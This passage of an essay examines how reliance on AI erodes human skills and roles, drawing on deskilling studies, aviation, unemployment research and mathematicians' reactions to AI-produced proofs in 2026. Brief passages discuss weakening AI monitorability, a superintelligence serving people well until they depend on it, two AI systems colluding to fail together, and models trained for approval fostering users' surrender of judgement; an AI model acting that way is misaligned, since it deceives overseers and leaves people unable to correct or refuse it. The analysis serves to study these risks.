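The seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and were slightly faster. Others who copied them might not do as well, because the programmers chose their own methods and the more skilled ones may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny. Anthropic, where the study was done, adds that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill.

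AI agents that write whole programs leave less for the programmer to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that they raise productivity but harm understanding. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) finds that people hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant if feedback makes them reflect on how they are thinking.

Nobody yet knows how large these effects are across a society, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Whether people are learning can be measured in experiments, but only in small groups. A country could therefore be training less skilled programmers even as every measure it collected of their output rose.

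### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI what to believe, whom to trust and what to say to their partners. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might give users a false picture of reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. Some users asked the AI for romantic messages word for word, appeared to send them unchanged, and came straight back for the next. Some users later regretted messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". In most cases, however, Sharma and colleagues couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they measured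 the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could be misleading, because the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed over that year. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which is more worrying. A company that trained its models to win approval could end up encouraging people to hand over their judgement without getting any complaints.

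Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power only if the person can no longer see the world accurately or act on her own values. In their example, somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost power.

People also have to judge the machines themselves. Companies increasingly have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning, and block anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening in the most capable models, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, had described in May how this might happen.

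This loss of oversight comes from changes in the machines, so even someone who kept all her skills could become less able to tell what an AI was doing.

### When a lost skill matters

Few people can still do long division quickly, and little harm has come of it, because calculators are cheap, almost never wrong and have no aims of their own. Accepting some deskilling can even be sensible. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients if they have never used AI, 36% when it is on, and 22% when it is off and they have come to rely on it. If the AI is on for a fraction *u* of examinations, they find adenomas in

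36*u* + 22(1 − *u*) per cent of patients,

which is more than 28% when *u* is above 6/14, or about 43%. A hospital whose AI nearly always worked would do better with it, deskilled doctors and all. But if the AI brought detection up to only 25%, as in Poland, the hospital would do better without it, however reliable it was.

Reliability wouldn't be enough reason to depend on a superintelligence. A machine with goals of its own would have good reason to serve people well until they couldn't manage without it. Twenty years of excellent service would show that it was competent, but would be much weaker evidence of what it would do once people had no alternative. During those years, people would also have been giving up the skills they needed to manage without it.

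Human skills would be of limited use in checking a superintelligence's work. A doctor can confirm that a marked spot is an adenoma, but she couldn't evaluate a treatment based on biology that no person understood. She could still see whether her patients recovered. Some difficult work is much easier to check than to do. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found, as long as people understand what the theorem means. Advice about a war or a new constitution can't be checked this way, and by the time people see the results, it may be too late to change course.

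People's ability to refuse the machines' help depends on their practical skills. If a country had three months of stored food but needed 18 months to get its farms going without machines, switching the machines off would amount to suicide, as Kaczynski described. If people could restart the farms in two months, switching the machines off would be miserable but survivable, and the threat to do so would give them some bargaining power. They would lose that power as their food stocks ran down or their farmers forgot how to farm.

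### Practice and standby systems

Airlines have dealt with pilots' reliance on automation for decades, and Fortune (2025) mentions aviation as a field where such reliance has come at the expense of safety. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The plane could still fly, but the crew pulled its nose up until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

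In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. It also issued a rule that, among other things, required airlines to train crews in simulators to recover from stalls. The agency estimated that the rule would cost roughly $300 million and bring benefits worth about twice that. It is hard to tell how much manual practice has affected safety, because crashes are rare and aircraft and training have changed in many other ways.

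Practice may also preserve the wrong skills. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the plane by hand, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Like the programmers who struggled to find errors, they had most difficulty with the skills people need when automation goes wrong.

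Regular days without the machine may not be enough to maintain skill. If AI did cause the Polish doctors' decline, it did so even though they worked without it about half the time. Pilots in a simulator have an instructor who sets up problems and tells them what they missed, whereas a doctor who overlooks an adenoma may never find out.

People can revive a skill while some of them still have it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam GPS. Sharma and colleagues use this skill as an example of a harmless loss, but it mattered again once somebody might deliberately disable the technology that had replaced it.

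Standby systems protect people without requiring everyone to stay skilled, but they work well only if they don't fail for the same reason as the main system. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply, and the standby generators started as planned. The same earthquake caused a tsunami, which then flooded most of them.

Suppose a main system and its standby each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both are down together on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they are down together on about 0.11% of days, or once every two and a half years. An AI that monitors another AI, or serves as its backup, has the same weakness to shared causes of failure if one company trained both on similar data. Two superintelligences could also agree to fail at the same time.

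A standby run by people would avoid this, and a rich, automated economy could easily spare the workers, since nobody would need them for anything else. Equipment would be a bigger problem. If machines had redesigned the power grid to need thousands of adjustments a second, people couldn't run it however much they practised. They would need a separate, simpler system that could keep everyone alive, and they would have to keep the machines from controlling it.

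## What happens to people whose role disappears

Standby farms and power stations would give some people a job that mattered, but most people would have no such role. Nobody has lived in a world like that, though researchers have closely followed some people who lost a role. People who lose a job usually lose the income too, so it is hard to tell whether they miss the money or being needed. This is easier to tell in some situations than in others.

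| What happens | Income | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A factory closes | Falls | Ends |
| A town guarantees jobs to the unemployed | Rises | Begins |
| Some refugees get paid work and others get the same money without it | Equal | Only the first group has one |
| An unemployed person reaches retirement age | Hardly changes | Still none, but nobody expects one |
| Someone wins a lottery or receives monthly cash | Rises | Continues unless she quits |
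| Machines surpass a professor at her own subject | Hardly changes at first | Continues, though a machine could do much of it |

### Marienthal in 1931 and 2021

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed in 1929. By late 1931, when researchers arrived, unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes villagers who did less with their free time even though they had more of it than ever. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democrats' serious newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers, even though it cost the unemployed only four groschen. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27%. The villagers also stopped weeding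 the paths in the park, which they had once been proud of.

The researchers asked villagers to write down what they did each hour. Many men could account for only a few events, such as getting up, eating and fetching the milk. One filled a gap with the words "in the meantime midday comes round". Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning idle and 41 the afternoon, not counting those who played cards at the Workmen's Club.

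Their wives lived on the same money but still had cooking, washing and mending to do. They kept their sense of time, and some complained that their husbands now came late to lunch. Jahoda and her co-authors called the women "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". This is some evidence that the men suffered from idleness as well as poverty, though the different expectations men and women had grown up with may also explain the contrast. Many of the women still wanted to go back to the factory, even though when they worked there they had to do the housework at night after an eight-hour shift. One said she wanted this not only for the money, but because she was "stuck here alone between one's own four walls".

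Money mattered too. Jahoda and colleagues sorted families by attitude. Those they called unbroken had 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, the resigned 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. A difference of five schillings could decide whether a family bought sugar or saccharine, or whether the children had shoes to wear to school. Poverty may have caused the despair, but people in despair may also have been worse at finding odd jobs.

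Marie Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for their time, contact with others, status, regular activity and a common purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly from lack of money, which stops them from planning their lives. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, concludes that both were partly right. It cites a survey of unemployed Australians in which financial strain best predicted how people felt. Status, time structure and common purpose also helped to predict it, but contact with others and regular activity did not.

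Losing a job can do lasting harm even where the state replaces much of the income. In a Danish study that Chan and her co-authors cite, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of death that year, and still an 11% higher risk 20 years later. Some research also finds that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, even though they feel about as good from hour to hour because they spend more time on leisure.

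Lazarsfeld wrote in 1971 that the effects of idleness were probably the study's most important subject. He noted that Austria had paid the unemployed a dole, while the United States had given many of them public work. From 2020 to 2024, Austria's employment service tried something closer to the American approach in the municipality that includes Marienthal, guaranteeing a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months.

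Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in a job programme in pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. Some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most worked for a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly residents, for at least the minimum wage. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one refused.

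In February 2021, when only the early starters had jobs, they scored 0.73 on a scale of well-being from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for those still waiting. They also scored higher on a combined measure of pay and the benefits on Jahoda's list, with a clear gain in feeling recognised by others. Smaller gains in time structure and common purpose could have been due to chance, since only 43 people answered those questions. Comparisons with unemployed people in nearby towns suggest that most of the benefits lasted into later years. But the early starters also had a higher average income, €1,280 a month instead of €888, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having a role.

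### Paid work against the same money

The closest test comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. People in the study spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or at other leisure, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 of them to three groups. The first group worked three days a week for two months, walking around their part of the camp four times a day to count what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. The second group received the same money for answering a weekly survey, and the third answered the survey for a small fee.

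An index combining depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures rose by 0.21 in the group that worked, relative to the group that received only the small fee. It rose by 0.06 in the group that received the larger payment without working, which could have been due to chance. Workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the third group, felt ill less often, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests.

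At the end of the study, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week of work. About 69% were willing to do it for nothing. Of these, 77%, or more than half of all the workers, still preferred the unpaid work to an easy activity that paid about $2.50, which was as much as the average person in the study had in savings.

It is less clear what the workers valued about the job. They felt more valuable to their families than people who received the same money without working, so earning the money seems to have mattered. Hussam and her co-authors found little sign that companionship or service to the community explained the benefit, but they didn't randomly vary either one. They also warn against applying the result too widely, because the job was light, public and short, and the refugees had very little else to do.

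The experiment also doesn't show whether a job has to be necessary. The refugees had no particular reason to think a machine should be doing the counting. After superintelligence, a person with the same job would know a camera could do it better, and she might feel foolish doing it by hand.

State jobs in the Gulf countries are one sign that light work can satisfy people. Before oil prices crashed in 2014, most of these countries employed the majority of their working citizens in the public sector. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries say they are happier than private ones, and that many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a state job came up. But these jobs also offered higher pay and better security, so their popularity is weak evidence that people felt needed.

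Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from other people's expectation that the unemployed should be working, which ends when they retire. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and officially retired, although they were no more useful than before and their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the age of early retirement.

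A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people nearby are also out of work. This is encouraging for a world in which nobody works, because the unemployed today live mostly among people who have jobs, and there would be less reason for shame if everyone lost theirs. Marienthal is a counterexample, because its people lost their work together and most still became resigned or worse. But they were also desperately poor, and Jahoda and her co-authors suspected that despair would have set in at a higher income if their neighbours had kept their jobs.

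### Windfalls, monthly cash and retirement

Lottery winners gain money and can keep their role if they want it. In studies of American and Swedish winners cited by Chan and her co-authors, 85–89% went on working, though many of the Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000 in today's money, which would earn about $16,000 a year at 4% interest, so most winners couldn't comfortably have retired on it. But in one American study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if they saw work as central to their identity or had rewarding jobs.

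Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players and found in 2020 that people who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

Large cash trials have had similar results. From 2020 to 2023, the American organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Results published in 2024 showed that people who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the others. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had disappeared by the second.

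In Germany, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as the comparison group did, and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction.

These trials are good evidence against the fear that people with a basic income would stop working at once, but much weaker evidence about people who have no work to go to. The recipients knew when the payments would end, so giving up a career would have been reckless, and they lived in economies where their work was still needed.

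Retired people no longer work for pay, and most of them do well. A study that Chan and colleagues describe found that well-being stayed much the same after retirement for about 70% of retirees. It fell at first and then recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%, often because they had disliked their jobs. The study found no group with a permanent decline, though it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. However, retirement appears to harm memory and other mental abilities. Older people who volunteer, sometimes for only an hour or two a week, tend to be healthier and have a stronger sense of purpose.

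The 20% to 30% of retirees who say that illness, redundancy or family duties forced them to stop working do much worse than those who chose to stop. Class also matters. Stevenson cites research in which people on lower incomes gained a sense of purpose when they retired. Someone who spent 40 years on an assembly line may find it easier to give up work than a surgeon.

Retirement is gentler than redundancy after superintelligence would be. A retired nurse can remember the patients she helped, while a 20-year-old who had never been needed would have no such memories. Retirees are also still needed to look after grandchildren and run charities.

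Stevenson describes American housewives as another group who lost much of their old role without losing their income. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much heavy work from their homes in the twentieth century. At first, standards rose to fill the time. Mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965, more than mothers and fathers together did in later surveys. By then Betty Friedan had called housewives' unhappiness "the problem that has no name". Many women later found new purposes in education, politics and paid work, and the share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. They could do this because employers needed them, so their recovery would be hard to repeat once machines did all the work.

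### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. People have stayed interested in chess, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic, online streaming and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy.

Prize money for the world chess championship has had no clear trend. The 1972 match paid $250,000, or about $1.9 million in 2024 dollars. The 1990 match, the last between the rivals Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, paid about $7.2 million in 2024 dollars, and the 2024 match paid $2.5 million. Rivalries and sponsors seem to have affected the prizes more than computers have.

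Machines have changed how people play chess and Go. Chess professionals now prepare their openings with programs that calculate further ahead than any coach, which makes it harder to surprise an opponent. In the 2018 world chess championship, all 12 games at the normal speed were draws. Some leading players have since taken up a version in which the pieces start in a random order, so that nobody can memorise the opening. In Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021 and found that human players made better and more original moves after machines surpassed them.

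Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." He had also quarrelled with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. But he told the New York Times in 2024 that losing had felt like the collapse of his world.

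Most other leading professionals kept playing. Magnus Carlsen, who became the world's top-ranked chess player, was six when Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, so he could never have hoped to outplay every machine. People who grow up after such a defeat may not miss that hope, because they never had it.

This is good news for games, but people play chess because they enjoy it, not because anyone needs the moves, and they can quit when they stop enjoying it. Doctors and engineers work for results that other people want, regardless of who produces them. Mathematics is in between, since many people do it for pleasure but other scientists rely on the theorems.

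### Mathematics in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many well-known ones were solved each year. She counted an average of about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI.

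| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry |
| July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproves the Jacobian conjecture with Claude |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems |
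| 20 November | Alpöge publishes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers, made with Claude |

Mathematicians are useful to study because most professors are still drawing their salaries, so their reactions can't be mainly about lost income. For younger mathematicians, jobs are a large part of the worry. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, writes that a few months earlier, any one of the summer's results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track post.

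Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the angry audience kept interrupting him. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short statements about the October release, Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

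Other reactions concern status. David Bessis is a mathematician who left research to found a company. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), which appeared in April, before the most famous results, he argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, but that mathematicians give the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems. In one of his papers, the hard part was finding the right definitions, after which the proof was easy. But he made his reputation with a different paper, which used one of those definitions to settle a classical problem.

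If Bessis is right, AI has taken over the work that brought mathematicians prestige, but not necessarily the work that mattered most. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are worth making, but he was still sad that solving problems would no longer set them apart. Roman Sauer was less sure that people could keep the creative part for themselves. Two of OpenAI's solutions to very different problems relied on a trick from his own work, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". He thought mathematicians would shrink their own role if they limited themselves to work that still looked human.

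In a blog post quoted by Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he no longer expects to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He can still prove theorems and has no obvious reason to fear for his salary, but he can no longer think that a result might not exist without him.

In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports similar feelings among his colleagues. A doctoral student who had been stuck on a step in a proof watched ChatGPT solve it on the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving mathematics. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, has said publicly that he will never use AI.

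Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics, although he has lost something too. He had been leading an effort to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in September he announced that Anthropic had beaten him to it. Two people can evidently feel very differently about much the same loss, perhaps depending on whether they wanted to write the proof themselves or wanted it to exist.

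Twenty-five Fields medallists responded to the September result with an open letter. They call famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians measure their understanding, and warn that people could lose sight of that understanding if machines mass-produced answers. The economist Joshua Gans, who quotes the letter in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), finds this puzzling. He points out that nobody wrote such a letter when Grigori Perelman solved a Millennium problem by himself, and that mathematicians who value the process could ignore the machine's answer and work on the problem anyway.

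The comparison with Perelman is weak, since other mathematicians studied his proof until they understood it, and hard problems remained for them to solve. Gans's second point is better, but he admits that people don't usually behave like that. Bessis, for example, says he announced what he considers his best theorem on a slide at his last invited conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped that a younger mathematician would do so, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive, even though the understanding was still available to anyone who wanted it.

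People may have plenty to do for a while just understanding what the machines have found. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 17 million lines of computer code. A program has checked it, but no person has read it all, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would take more than 250,000 pages. Scholze has complained that when AI found two record-breaking elliptic curves (objects in number theory), it gave only the equations. The previous record came with a geometric explanation, he said, but this time "we didn't *learn* anything really." An independent committee of senior mathematicians has asked AI companies to pay for people to study such results.

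Teaching mathematics might not last as a human role either. Machines that can find a proof may soon explain it better than a professor could. People would then still enjoy understanding mathematics, but students would no longer need a person to teach them.

These reactions are an imperfect guide to how people would feel in the long run. Proofs and Prompts collected its responses from people who chose to write in and published them two days after the October release, and even the September result is only three months old. Lee Sedol retired more than three years after losing to AlphaGo. Mathematicians may also cope worse than most people without their work, as Lederman suspected of academics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine for a lot of other ...", but a warehouse worker with a secure income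 might be delighted to leave his job to a robot. Students who take up mathematics from 2027 will be closer to Carlsen's position than to Lee's, because they will choose the subject knowing that machines are better at it.
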